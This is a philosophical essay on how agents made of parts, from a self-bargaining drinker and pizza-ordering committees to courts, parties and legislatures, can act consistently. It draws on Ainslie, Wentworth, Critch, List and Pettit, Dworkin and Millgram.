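A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a drinker, Cheever, who often makes plans in the morning that he frustrates in the afternoon. Suppose someone like him passes a bar every second day. A drink is worth 60 to him immediately, and staying sober brings him a reward worth 100 the next day. As with Ana, we discount each reward by dividing it by one plus the delay, but here we measure the delay in days instead of hours.

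Two days before he reaches the bar, a man values the drink at 60/3, or 20, and sobriety at 100/4, or 25, so he sincerely plans to walk past. At the door, he values the drink at 60 and sobriety at 100/2, or 50, so he goes in.

Suppose he decides about five visits together, beginning with today's. Drinking every time is worth 60 + 20 + 12 + 8.6 + 6.7, or about 107. Staying sober every time is worth 50 + 25 + 16.7 + 12.5 + 10, or about 114. Sobriety has the higher total because drinking is worth more only today, when the drink is immediate. Four visits are enough to change his choice, but with three he would still drink, by 92 to 91.7.

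Grouping choices like this would not help someone who discounted future rewards by the same percentage for each day of delay. Adding the later visits would multiply the totals for drinking and for sobriety by the same number, so whichever total was larger at the door would stay larger.

The difficulty is that Cheever can't actually make five decisions today. He can only drink or not drink, and he will face the next decision in two days' time. But he can treat today's choice as a sign of what he will do later. This is what a personal rule such as "I don't stop at the bar" does for him. If he breaks it today, he has less reason to expect that he will keep it next time. From where he stands at the door, there are four outcomes to compare:

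| Today | The next four visits | Total value today |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | Stays sober | 124 |
| Stays sober | Stays sober | 114 |
| Drinks | Drinks | 107 |
| Stays sober | Drinks | 97 |

A drinker would most like to drink today and be sober afterwards. He will have the same preference in two days, and again two days after that, and if he acts on it every time, he will never be sober. He can instead bargain with his later selves, staying sober today on the understanding that they will do the same. The only thing enforcing this bargain is that drinking today would give them less reason to stay sober.

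A rule like this can make Cheever's conduct consistent without removing the conflict. He still prefers today's drink to tomorrow's sobriety by 60 to 50. But if he thinks drinking today means drinking on the next four visits too, he would also lose about 17 in later benefits, more than the 10 he would gain. So he walks past, but he still wants a drink and could still serve as Socrates' example of a divided soul.

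Unlike a ruling drive, the bargain does not require a wise part inside Cheever. The parties are all Cheever, with his ordinary abilities, on different afternoons. Unlike endorsement, the bargain also explains how he might get past the bar. But a creature needs some unity over time to bargain with its future. Cheever has to remember what he did last time, recognise today's choice as one of the same kind, and care at least a little about what happens to him next week. Ainslie's account is therefore better at explaining how people become more unified than how they came to be unified at all.

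### Exceptions

The rule works only as long as Cheever believes that each choice affects the others. Suppose today is his birthday, and he tells himself that a birthday drink won't affect what he does on other days. He can then expect the best outcome in the table, worth 124, so he goes in. If he is sure that staying sober today would keep the rule intact, he will walk past only if he thinks there is at least roughly a 59 per cent chance that one drink would lead him to drink on all four later visits.

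One birthday drink may do no harm, but the same reasoning applies two days later, when a colleague is leaving, and two days after that, when he has had a hard week. Each exception gives him more evidence that the rule does not predict what he will do. Once he stops believing that it does, today's choice no longer affects what he expects to choose later, and he is back to comparing 60 with 50.

An exception for birthdays is safer than one for hard weeks, because Cheever can't arrange a birthday whenever he wants a drink, but he can nearly always find that he has had a hard week. This may be why some people find it easier to give up drinking altogether than to drink only when there is a good reason. The stricter rule leaves less to argue about, but it can also make a person afraid of harmless exceptions. If Cheever's sobriety depends on never making an exception, he may refuse a glass of champagne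 at his daughter's wedding, even though he would enjoy it and would not go back to the bar on Monday.

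## Whether subagents with different preferences can act as one

Cheever's bargain is between versions of one man who all want a drink and all want to be sober. The parts of a system may also have different preferences from one another. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term "subagent" for a part that can itself be described as having preferences. Much of their work on how subagents could act together grew out of an older argument about why anyone's preferences should be consistent.

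### The money pump

A guest at a sports camp prefers running to swimming, swimming to cycling, and cycling to running. She has a ticket for swimming. She pays a steward €1 to swap it for a running ticket, because she prefers running. She then pays €1 to swap the running ticket for a cycling ticket, and another €1 to swap the cycling ticket for a swimming ticket. She now has the ticket she started with and €3 less. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

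She could escape by refusing to pay for anything, however much she preferred it. *Money-Pump Arguments* rules this out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny amount to get it. The steward can therefore charge as little as a cent if necessary.

The example proves that someone with these preferences who always acts on them could lose money for nothing, but not that she will. Few people meet such a steward, and after one round she might notice what was happening and stop. She could also decide beforehand to stop at cycling, though she would then have to turn down swimming, which she prefers to cycling.

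Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. People outside AI safety often conclude from these arguments that agents are rationally required to have consistent preferences, while people in AI safety often conclude that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have them.

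The researcher Katja Grace doubts that losing the money gives the guest a reason to reform. The guest paid €3 for three swaps, each of which she thought was worth at least €1. If losing the €3 is a reason to change her preferences, it is unclear why she should ignore the three improvements. Grace also imagines someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. He will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, and he can repeat this until he is broke without making a trade he minds. In effect, he values every sum of money equally, so he could call it an improvement to become either more or less consistent.

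The guest would rather have a swimming ticket and €3 than just the ticket, but that is one more preference that clashes with the others, and she can't tell from the pump which one to give up. Most people in her position would revise their ranking of the sports, since they are much surer that they want the €3. That seems sensible, but it depends on how firmly they hold each preference, which they could have found out without losing any money.

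Jesse Richardson suggests a different reason to expect capable agents to avoid such cycles. An agent caught in one may not care about its losses, but something outside it, such as a training process, may have penalised them. This is a good reason to predict that few such agents will exist, but it doesn't answer Grace, who asked what reason the agent itself has to change.

### Two votes for every change

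Preferences can also fail to form a single ranking because they have gaps. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives the example of a two-member committee ordering a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, while the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee accepts any change that leaves neither member worse off. It will go from a plain pizza to either topping, and from either topping to both, but it won't swap one topping for the other.

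The committee has incomplete preferences, meaning it leaves some options unranked without treating them as equally good. Suppose both members would like a free drink, but neither would give up a favourite topping for one. The committee then refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom and a drink, or mushroom for pepperoni and a drink. If it thought the two pizzas equally good, a free drink would be enough to make it switch.

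No single utility function fits this behaviour, because the committee refuses both to trade mushroom for pepperoni with a drink and to trade pepperoni for mushroom. A utility function gives every option a number, and an agent that maximises it always moves to the higher number. If pepperoni's number is at least as high as mushroom's, then pepperoni with a drink must have a higher number than mushroom, and the committee should accept the first trade. If pepperoni's number is lower, the committee should accept the second.

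Nobody can pump money out of this committee, though. If a series of trades brought it back to its original pizza with less money, both members would be worse off, and neither agrees to a trade that makes them worse off. So the committee is coherent, in the sense that it doesn't undermine its own aims, even though it has no way to compare pepperoni with mushroom.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that contain no cycle, provided the number of options is finite. Each member gives every option a score, and the committee moves only to options that every member scores at least as high as the current one. For example, plain pizza scores (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1), and pepperoni with mushroom (1, 1). Two members are enough here, but more complicated preferences may need more.

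The method also covers preferences that depend on history. One of Wentworth's examples is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These seemingly inconsistent preferences contain no cycle if we count reaching New York from Washington and reaching it from Philadelphia as different situations. Similarly, if prices in a financial market return to an earlier level after wealth has passed from some traders to others, the market as a whole will hold different investments than before.

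Wentworth suspects that people are closer to committees than to maximisers of one utility function. But the argument shows only that a committee could have produced preferences that leave some options unranked. Someone who can't rank two careers may just know too little about them, and have no subagents that veto either choice.

### What vetoes cost

Wentworth partly changed his mind in a later article, *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that a committee whose members have vetoes misses gains that all of them want. For example, a committee of two might be about to get one of two equally likely offers. One is worth 3 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. Whichever offer comes, the member who would lose vetoes it, so both end up with 0.

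If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each has an expected gain of ½ × 3 + ½ × (−1) = 1. They then make the same choice as a single agent that adds both members' gains and accepts when the total is positive. An agent that gave one member's gains somewhat more weight than the other's would also accept both offers, so the agreement doesn't determine the exact weights.

The article's own example has two friends, John and David, who assign these utilities to three pizzas:

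| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, and both finish 1 better off.

This may be a bad deal for David if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Say that on 10 evenings a year they have mushroom and could switch to anchovy, and on 40 evenings they have anchovy and could switch to pepperoni. If neither uses his veto, John gains 70 over the year and David loses 20. The article's solution is to draw lots when they make the agreement. If John gives up his veto for certain and David has a one-in-four chance of giving up his, each can expect to gain 10. On average, they eat 10 more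 pepperoni pizzas, 10 fewer mushroom pizzas, and the same number of anchovy pizzas.

*Why Not Subagents?* concludes that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, and that this incentive disappears only once they behave like a single utility maximiser. The article presents this as a challenge to economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like one agent. If they are right, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

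### Looking ahead

Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems that would let people shut them down, so the article challenged his plan. In a reply posted underneath it, he argued that the article's argument works only against a short-sighted veto rule. John and David turn down anchovy because they compare it with the mushroom pizza they already have. If they knew that someone would offer them pepperoni next, they could accept both trades and end up with something they both prefer to mushroom. They could do this without deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom, and they could still leave that question open if no pepperoni were coming.

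A committee that can't see ahead doesn't know what it is missing, so its losses give it no reason to change. A far-sighted designer could improve it by completing its preferences beforehand, but the reason to complete them would then be the designer's, and the argument needs the committee itself to have one.

Wentworth answered that real agents may not know which offers they will get. Suppose there is only a one in four chance that pepperoni will be offered after anchovy. If they will take pepperoni when they can, John expects ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1, or 1.5, from accepting the anchovy, compared with 2 from keeping the mushroom. David expects 2.75 from accepting, compared with 1 from keeping. They still have no shared preference between the two options, and on Thornley's view neither choice would be a mistake. They may regret keeping the mushroom if pepperoni turns up, just as people can regret a reasonable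 gamble.

Thornley seems right that an agent can avoid waste without ranking everything. But looking ahead is easier for a single undecided person than for a committee. If one person can't rank anchovy against pepperoni, she can follow her earlier plan to switch without acting against any preference. David, however, prefers not to go through with the plan once the anchovy pizza is on the table, because doing so leaves him worse off by 1, and he can still veto it.

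### Keeping the agreement

The same thing happens with the two equally likely offers. When the offer worth 3 to the first member arrives, the second can keep the agreement and lose 1, or veto the offer and lose nothing. If nothing stops the second member from vetoing it, the first can foresee the veto, and they are back to getting 0 each.

Repetition can sometimes hold such an agreement together, as it does when Cheever bargains with his later selves. Suppose that a single broken promise would end the agreement for good, and that after each offer there is a 50 per cent chance of another. A member who would lose 1 by keeping the promise can then expect one more offer on average, worth 1 to them, so the expected gain equals the loss. If further offers are any likelier than that, the member does better by keeping the promise.

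Once no more offers are coming, the members need something else to hold them to the agreement. A court might enforce it, or they might be able to remove their own vetoes. The article considers subagents that sign contracts or modify themselves, and its conclusion depends heavily on this. It shows why members would want to become one agent, but they can do so only if each can give up a power it will later want back.

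### Members who disagree about the facts

In these examples, the members agree about how likely each offer is, so a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi applies to them. As *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains, when members share the same beliefs, every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that stay fixed. A plan is efficient if no other plan would be better for one member without being worse for another.

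This is no longer true when the members have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30, and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

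A robot that always gave Alice and Bob the same weights could not follow this plan. The colour doesn't affect how much either of them would enjoy the cake, so once the robot has seen the cake, it has no reason to divide a red one differently from a green one. The better plan is a bet between Alice and Bob on the cake's colour, with cake as the prize.

Critch proves that an efficient plan must use each member's own beliefs to evaluate how well an action would serve that member. It must also multiply each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the system has observed, which shifts weight towards the members who predicted those observations better.

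For example, two sisters, Maya and Lena, share a gardener who starts by giving their wishes equal weight. Maya thinks the probability of rain tonight is 0.9, and Lena thinks it is 0.3. If it rains, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 to 1 in Maya's favour. If it stays dry, they become 0.5 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.7, or 7 to 1 in Lena's favour.

The gardener has one bed to plant tomorrow. Vegetables would be worth 2 to Maya and nothing to Lena, while flowers would be worth 3 to Lena and nothing to Maya. We can assume that rain doesn't affect how well either grows. With equal weights, the gardener would plant flowers. After a wet night, Maya's weight is three times Lena's, so the gardener plants vegetables, which are now worth 3 × 2 compared with 1 × 3 for flowers. A neighbour who had heard about the flowers would probably think that the gardener had changed goals overnight, but the gardener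 is still following the original plan to plant vegetables after a wet night and flowers after a dry one. Maya thinks the chance of a wet night is 0.9, and Lena thinks the chance of a dry one is 0.7. By the sisters' own estimates, the plan is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 to Maya and 0.7 × 3 to Lena, or 3.9 in total. Planting flowers whatever the weather would be worth only 3.

Critch says this may seem odd, since the member who predicts better gains influence over the system's goals as well as its beliefs. He suggests that a person whose mind worked this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

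One can also describe the gardener as a single, fully coherent agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one, Maya's beliefs about the weather are right and only her wishes matter, and in the other the same is true of Lena. Rain is then evidence for Maya's world. The mathematics is exactly the same, but Critch calls the link between facts and values a fiction. Neither sister thinks that rain makes vegetables more important. The system can therefore behave just like one agent, even though no one in it holds the point of view that would explain its behaviour.

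The theorem doesn't determine the sisters' starting weights, and a plan that ignored Lena completely would be efficient too. It also assumes that each sister knows what the other believes and still isn't persuaded, whereas in practice Lena would probably ask Maya why she was so sure about the rain.

The agreement also gets harder to keep over time. If it rained ten nights in a row and neither sister changed her forecast, the weights would reach 59,049 to 1, and Lena would do better to hire her own gardener. Critch and Russell therefore add the condition that the members must be willing to uphold the contract after it has settled their bets.

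### Coalitions inside an agent

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses the problem of keeping agreements. He proposes treating an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and understand their situation. The agent also has a general goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal has to bargain with the others. Outside pressures can strengthen some goals' bargaining positions and make binding agreements easier or harder, but they don't dictate the result.

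On this view, a goal can keep its influence long after the agent becomes much cleverer, because it gained that influence early. Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. He compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

It is unclear what would make such agreements binding inside one mind, where no court can enforce them. Ngo suggests that an agent might reason from symmetry that if it breaks its past self's promises, it can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This might persuade an agent whose old promises are easy to keep, and Ngo thinks they often are, since later selves tend to have more resources. He recognises that the argument is less persuasive when an earlier self, out of ignorance, made a promise that is hard to keep. He describes the proposal as speculative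 and vague.

Another option is to use procedures that don't depend on promises. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the first has a reason to cut fairly, and neither has to trust the other. But most decisions are harder to arrange this way.

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that a good mathematical theory of agents made of agents should use the same kind of object at every level. If the members are agents but their votes produce only a contract, the theory has not explained how they could make up a larger agent.

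### Pooling

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that meets this condition. They represent each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, which describes both what the agent expects and what it tries to bring about. An outcome's value to an agent is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, so the agent prefers outcomes it considers more likely. They chose the logarithm because training a language model amounts to raising the log-probability of its training text.

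Linear and logarithmic pooling are two ways to combine members into a larger agent. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so they add up to 1. With two equally weighted members, this means multiplying their probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root before rescaling.

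A member gains from pooling if it can expect a higher value when the pool determines the outcome than when it decides alone. For example, suppose John and David both strongly favour sausage pizza but disagree about the alternatives. The last column of the table shows the value John can expect if each set of probabilities determines what they eat. David's results mirror John's.

| Probabilities used | Sausage | Mushroom | Anchovy | Expected value for John |
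|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| David's | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.458 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

Both friends lose from linear pooling and gain from logarithmic pooling. The logarithmic pool makes sausage more likely than either friend did alone, because multiplying their probabilities gives little weight to any outcome that one of them considers very unlikely. For John, the extra chance of sausage and the smaller chance of mushroom outweigh the greater risk of anchovy.

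Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit some members without harming others. Linear pooling works like picking a member at random and letting that member's probabilities decide. The member who can expect the highest value when acting alone cannot gain from this. When another member is picked, the first member can't expect more than the picked member does, and the picked member expects no more than the first would have had alone. The first member will therefore lose if the two members differ at all.

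Logarithmic pooling has the same problem when there are only two outcomes. If John gives sausage a higher probability than David does, the pool's probability will be somewhere between theirs. Because it is lower than John's, John can gain only if he gave sausage less than 50 per cent. Because it is higher than David's, David can gain only if he gave sausage more than 50 per cent. They can't both gain, since David would then have given sausage a higher probability than John did. With three or more outcomes, they can share a favourite and still disagree about the rest.

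Even then, Lee and colleagues show that some groups have no set of weights that would benefit every member. They also measure value by the logarithm of probability, so a member can gain only if the pool is more predictable than the member would be alone. This measure may suit a system trained to predict text, but it fits people less well. Someone who eats sausage pizza nine times out of ten may value the tenth evening because it is different.

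They also prove that any agent of this kind can be divided into any number of distinct members. Such a division is therefore no evidence that the agent has real parts. Lee and colleagues say that the members need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses. For example, a woman who joins a start-up may get more of what she wants overall, while the part of her that wants sleep gets less of it.

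## How consistent members can form an inconsistent group

John, David and the two sisters wanted different things and needed a plan that suited everyone. Groups also have to combine opinions about what is true, which can go wrong even when nobody has anything to gain. Legal scholars noticed this problem first. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of judging ignored the fact that appeal judges nearly always decide as a group. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit later argued that the problem affects any group that has to reason about connected questions.

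### Three judges and a contract

One of the examples in List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, is a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if there was a valid contract (P) and he did something that would breach it (Q), and not otherwise. Finding him liable therefore amounts to accepting "P and Q". The three judges vote as follows:

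| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court settles every question by majority, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he is not liable. No judge believes all three. The majorities on the contract and on the breach are different pairs of judges. Only the first judge belongs to both pairs, so only one of the three finds the defendant liable.

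The court could count votes only on liability, in which case the defendant goes free, or only on P and Q, in which case he loses. List and Pettit call this choice the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question, or it can make sure its own views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

### The theorem

It would be natural to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit prove that many other rules fail too. They consider a group of at least two members who must judge P, Q, "P and Q", and the denial of "P and Q". A rule takes the members' judgements and produces the group's. They ask it to meet three conditions:

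- Universal domain: the rule gives a result whatever combination of views the members hold, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which views. If two judges exchanged all their opinions, the court's judgements would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or neither.

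The group's judgements must also be rational in the way the members' are. They must be complete, meaning that the group accepts each proposition or its denial, and consistent, meaning that it never accepts both. They must be deductively closed, so that the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts. The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all of these demands.

The votes of the three judges suffice to prove the result for a group of three. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of "P and Q". Under anonymity, only the number of supporters matters, and under systematicity, the court must treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, the first two imply "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted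 the denial. But "P and Q" implies P, which the court has not accepted.

Larger odd-numbered groups can fail in the same way. If we add members two at a time, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, the three propositions still have equal support. Even-numbered groups can fail more simply, by splitting equally over "P and Q". Under the rule, the group must then accept both the proposition and its denial, or neither.

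The proof holds whatever the rule does with a given number of votes, so it applies to two-thirds majorities and even to a rule that always sides with the minority. But it relies heavily on systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is the most controversial of the three conditions. A lawyer might say that liability was never a separate question, since the law makes it depend on the other two. The theorem is therefore most useful for working out what a group has to give up to be consistent.

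### What each solution gives up

A court that votes only on P and Q, and then draws the conclusion, gives up systematicity. Two judges are enough to make the court accept P but not to make it deny liability. This procedure works well when everyone agrees on which questions come first. Often they don't, because one person's premise can be another's conclusion. Someone certain that the defendant owes nothing may take that as a reason to doubt that he breached the contract.

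Deciding in sequence gives up systematicity too. The group takes a majority vote on each question in turn, unless its earlier decisions have already settled the answer. The outcome can then depend on the order of the questions, even though no judge changes their mind:

| First vote | Second vote | What the court must then accept |
|---|---|---|
| P: yes | Q: yes | The defendant is liable |
| P: yes | P and Q: no | There was a contract but no breach |
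| Q: yes | P and Q: no | There was no valid contract |

Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among three consistent verdicts.

If the court adopts the opinions of one judge, it will be as consistent as that judge, and it will treat every proposition alike. But it gives up anonymity, since it would reach a different verdict if that judge swapped opinions with a colleague. List and Pettit think company directors have a limited version of this power, which they can use to keep the company's judgements consistent as long as the shareholders don't revolt.

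We can instead drop universal domain if the members' views are similar enough. Suppose we can line up the members so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If their number is odd, the member in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the group ends up with that member's views. The three judges can't form such a line. The first judge would have to stand in the middle to keep the supporters of P together and the supporters of Q together, but that judge is the only supporter of liability and would have an opponent on each side.

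Finally, a group can give up completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. With three questions, requiring more than two thirds prevents contradictions. If P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each had that much support, fewer than a third of the members would reject each one, so at least one member would accept all three and be inconsistent. In a court of three, however, this rule requires unanimity, so this court would leave all three questions undecided.

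### From consistent groups to group agents

Unlike a court, which can see its questions side by side, the political party in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) votes on them months apart. In March its members vote not to raise taxes, and in June they vote to spend more on defence. In September they have to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member wants to cut other spending to pay for defence, another wants to cut defence to pay for other spending, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget is workable, but different majorities oppose higher taxes, support more defence spending, and support more spending on everything else. If the party has ruled out borrowing, it can't do all three.

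Pettit argues that a party with a purpose cannot go on like this, because voters would laugh at it and its policies would undo one another. It has to let some of its earlier decisions settle later ones. It may sometimes drop an old promise instead, but if it did so every time, nobody could rely on its promises. Pettit allows that real parties sometimes get away with budgets that don't add up, but he claims that a group could hardly do this all the time and still be effective.

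Pettit also assumes, much as Davidson did, that an agent must keep its beliefs and aims reasonably consistent over time and act on them. A group that reasons from its own record can do this, so he concludes that it is an agent. A country's population is not an agent in this sense. A poll may show that it wants both lower taxes and higher spending, but nobody can fairly accuse it of breaking its word, because it has no procedure for keeping its opinions consistent.

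A group agent's opinions may differ greatly from its members'. In another of Pettit's examples, three people who own the company they work for must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so each condition passes by two votes to one. If the company decides by the votes on the conditions, it gives up the pay rise, although all three workers think it should not.

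Three workers at another company might also oppose giving up the rise, but only because they all think the danger is slight. Their company would keep the rise. Both groups of workers are unanimous about the pay rise, yet their companies reach opposite decisions. A group's view is therefore not a simple function of its members' views, since knowing only what the members thought about the pay rise would not be enough to work out what their company would decide.

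### The objection that only the members act

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor. In his example, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most workers are. On this view, a company with three workers contains three agents, and counting the company as a fourth would count the same people twice.

Pettit can reply that Quinton's translation gives the wrong answer for the first company. All of its members oppose giving up the pay rise, so by Quinton's method the company opposes it too, but the company is about to give it up. Pettit still thinks that the workers' judgments, together with their willingness to follow the procedure, determine everything the company judges. The company acts only through them, and it has no perceptions or memories of its own. He calls such groups persons of a "bloodless, bounded,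 and crudely robotic variety". He also thinks, unlike Rovane, that the human being always has priority and must decide whether to act for the group.

The reply succeeds against Quinton, but a more careful critic could say that three workers and a rule explain everything. The critic could add that the workers may not answer honestly. Suppose the worker who thinks the danger is serious but the device is useless can predict how the others will vote. If he calls the danger slight, the condition that the danger is serious fails by two votes to one, and everybody keeps their pay rise. The company's "reasoning" would then result from his tactics.

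This point is serious for groups whose members vote tactically, because an observer would predict such a group better by studying its members. It has less force against a group whose procedure outlasts its members. If a party keeps a promise for twenty years while most of its membership changes, its record predicts what it will do better than the private opinions of its current members. Dennett's Martians, who could track every particle in a stockbroker but missed the order for shares, would miss this pattern too. So some groups are probably more fully agents than others, and telling which requires looking at how each one actually makes decisions.

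### Police dogs in the park

A legislature is a hard case because courts must interpret its statutes long after the vote. Suppose three equal-sized parties vote on a law about parks. One clause says dogs must be on leads, and another says "dog" includes police dogs. The first party supports both clauses. The second wants leads, but not for police dogs. The third opposes leads altogether, but thinks the police should have to follow whatever rules there are. Both clauses pass two to one. If the legislature had voted only on whether police dogs should be on leads, the proposal would have lost two to one.

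A year later, an officer lets her dog off its lead to chase a thief across a park. A judge who asks whether parliament meant to forbid this gets one answer from reading the text and another from counting the members who meant to forbid it.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle would call the judge's question a bad one. He argued in 1992 that Congress is "a 'they', not an 'it'", and that the idea of legislative intent contradicts itself. Collins and Tan add in *Legislative Intent and Agency* that many legislators never read the whole of a bill, and some vote for it as part of a bargain, so they may have no intention about its meaning or may hide the one they have.

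The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin seems to say the opposite. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he asks judges to read the law, as far as they can, as if a single author, whom he calls the community personified, had written all of it to express a coherent set of principles. He also compares judges to novelists who take turns writing the chapters of one book. Unlike the poets of linked verse, each novelist has to make the whole book as good as it can be, given what the others have already written.

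In the case of the dog, the judge might notice that other statutes let the police break speed limits and enter private land when chasing someone. She could propose the principle that ordinary safety rules give way to urgent police work, and conclude that the lead rule has an exception for pursuits.

### A fact about lawmakers or a duty on readers

Dworkin's single author is an instruction to readers, rather like Nehamas's postulated author of a novel. It doesn't describe the lawmakers, so the three parties' lack of a shared principle about dogs or the police doesn't refute him. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Dworkin's Law & Justice* quotes him as saying that a judge of this kind makes no "simple-minded claim about the motives of past statesmen", which a cynic could easily refute. She proposes a principle that fits part of the existing law and also justifies it. Collins and Tan place Dworkin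 with Shepsle among the sceptics about legislative intent, and Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, counts Dworkin's approach among those that start from doubt that Congress has any real intention on hard questions. So Dworkin and Shepsle largely agree about legislatures.

This instruction also has a different basis from Davidson's principle of charity, because the judge can understand both clauses about dogs without supposing that one person wrote them. Dworkin's reason for it is moral. We respect people who stick to their principles even when we disagree with them, and he thinks citizens can demand the same integrity from a state that makes them obey.

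Whether we should demand coherence from every public body is open to dispute. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) begin *The Many as One* with Liza, who puts down her book to work on an essay. Her reasons for doing this rest on other reasons, which in principle should make sense of her decision. *On the many as one*, a reply to their article, points out that nobody expects this kind of unity from the traders in a market, and asks whether we should expect it from a legislature or a court. The three parties have a fair case for saying no. Each was faithful to its own voters, and the odd result about police dogs came from a compromise that none of them had to defend as a whole.

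Collins and Tan think there is a fact to discover after all, but about the legislature rather than the legislators. They borrow Rovane's idea of a point of view and argue that a parliament's procedures determine what belongs to it. For Australia, they include the text of the bills it has passed, the official explanations of those bills, ministers' speeches introducing them, committee reports, earlier statutes, and common knowledge about the subject. They exclude what individual members privately wanted. They say that all the staff of a university might want to bring down the government without the university wanting it.

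On their account, the judge in the dog case could consider the same statutes about police pursuits as Dworkin's judge and might reach the same decision. But she would be reporting what parliament was already committed to, and could not choose a reading because it was morally better. Collins and Tan also use their account to explain how courts handle conflicting statutes. Courts treat them as soldiers treat conflicting orders from a commander. They first look for a way to obey both, and if there is none, they follow the later one.

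This describes the courts well, but it is less clear how much of the consistency belongs to parliament. Parliament votes clause by clause and bill by bill, the same procedure that led the three judges to an inconsistent result. Its rules may require a minister to give reasons for each bill, but two bills can conflict even when there are good reasons for each. When they do, a judge often reconciles them, and Collins and Tan say that judges' opinions about policy are not part of the legislature's point of view.

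Judges who follow Dworkin's instruction to read the law as the work of one author may, however, gradually make that description more accurate. If the court decides that officers may unleash their dogs during a chase, the next judge must consider that decision when an officer rides a horse across the flower beds. After many such cases, the law on police pursuits could become fairly consistent, much as Pettit's party becomes consistent by reasoning from its own record. The law would then look like one author's work, though the judges would have supplied much of the plan.

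## What disunified agency looks like in people

It is much harder to tell whether one person has parts than to count the judges on a court, and most people who might have parts lead ordinary lives. A surgeon, for example, may also play the fiddle in a folk band. When she operates, she thinks a good decision is the one least likely to go wrong. In the band, she thinks a player who never risks a wrong note is dull. She is clear about both standards, but nobody has ever asked her to weigh the value of a good concert against that of uneventful operations.

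### Separate standards for separate roles

Millgram thinks many people live this way. He argues against the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains agency in terms of plans and policies. A policy is an open-ended plan for every occasion of a certain kind, and the most important policies settle what counts as a reason and how much weight it gets. For example, a hiring committee might give a lot of weight to a candidate's field, use affirmative action only to break ties, and ignore rank. On Bratman's account, lasting policies of this kind make someone the same agent over time, as long as the policies don't conflict. Those policies also determine what someone really wants, as opposed to what they merely feel drawn to.

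Millgram doubts the last step, because what holds a thing together may not speak for it. For example, the police help hold a state together, but a police chief's opinions are not the state's.

Millgram's main objection is based on how humans specialize. Other species specialize over many generations, by growing longer necks, for instance. A human specializes by learning, and can later drop one specialism and learn another. Each specialism has its own vocabulary and standards of success, and most of them are social roles. Millgram concludes that human agency is segmented. Within a role, someone's policies may fit together as closely as Bratman would want. But normally no further policy connects one role's policies to another's, and no common scale ranks the values of different roles.

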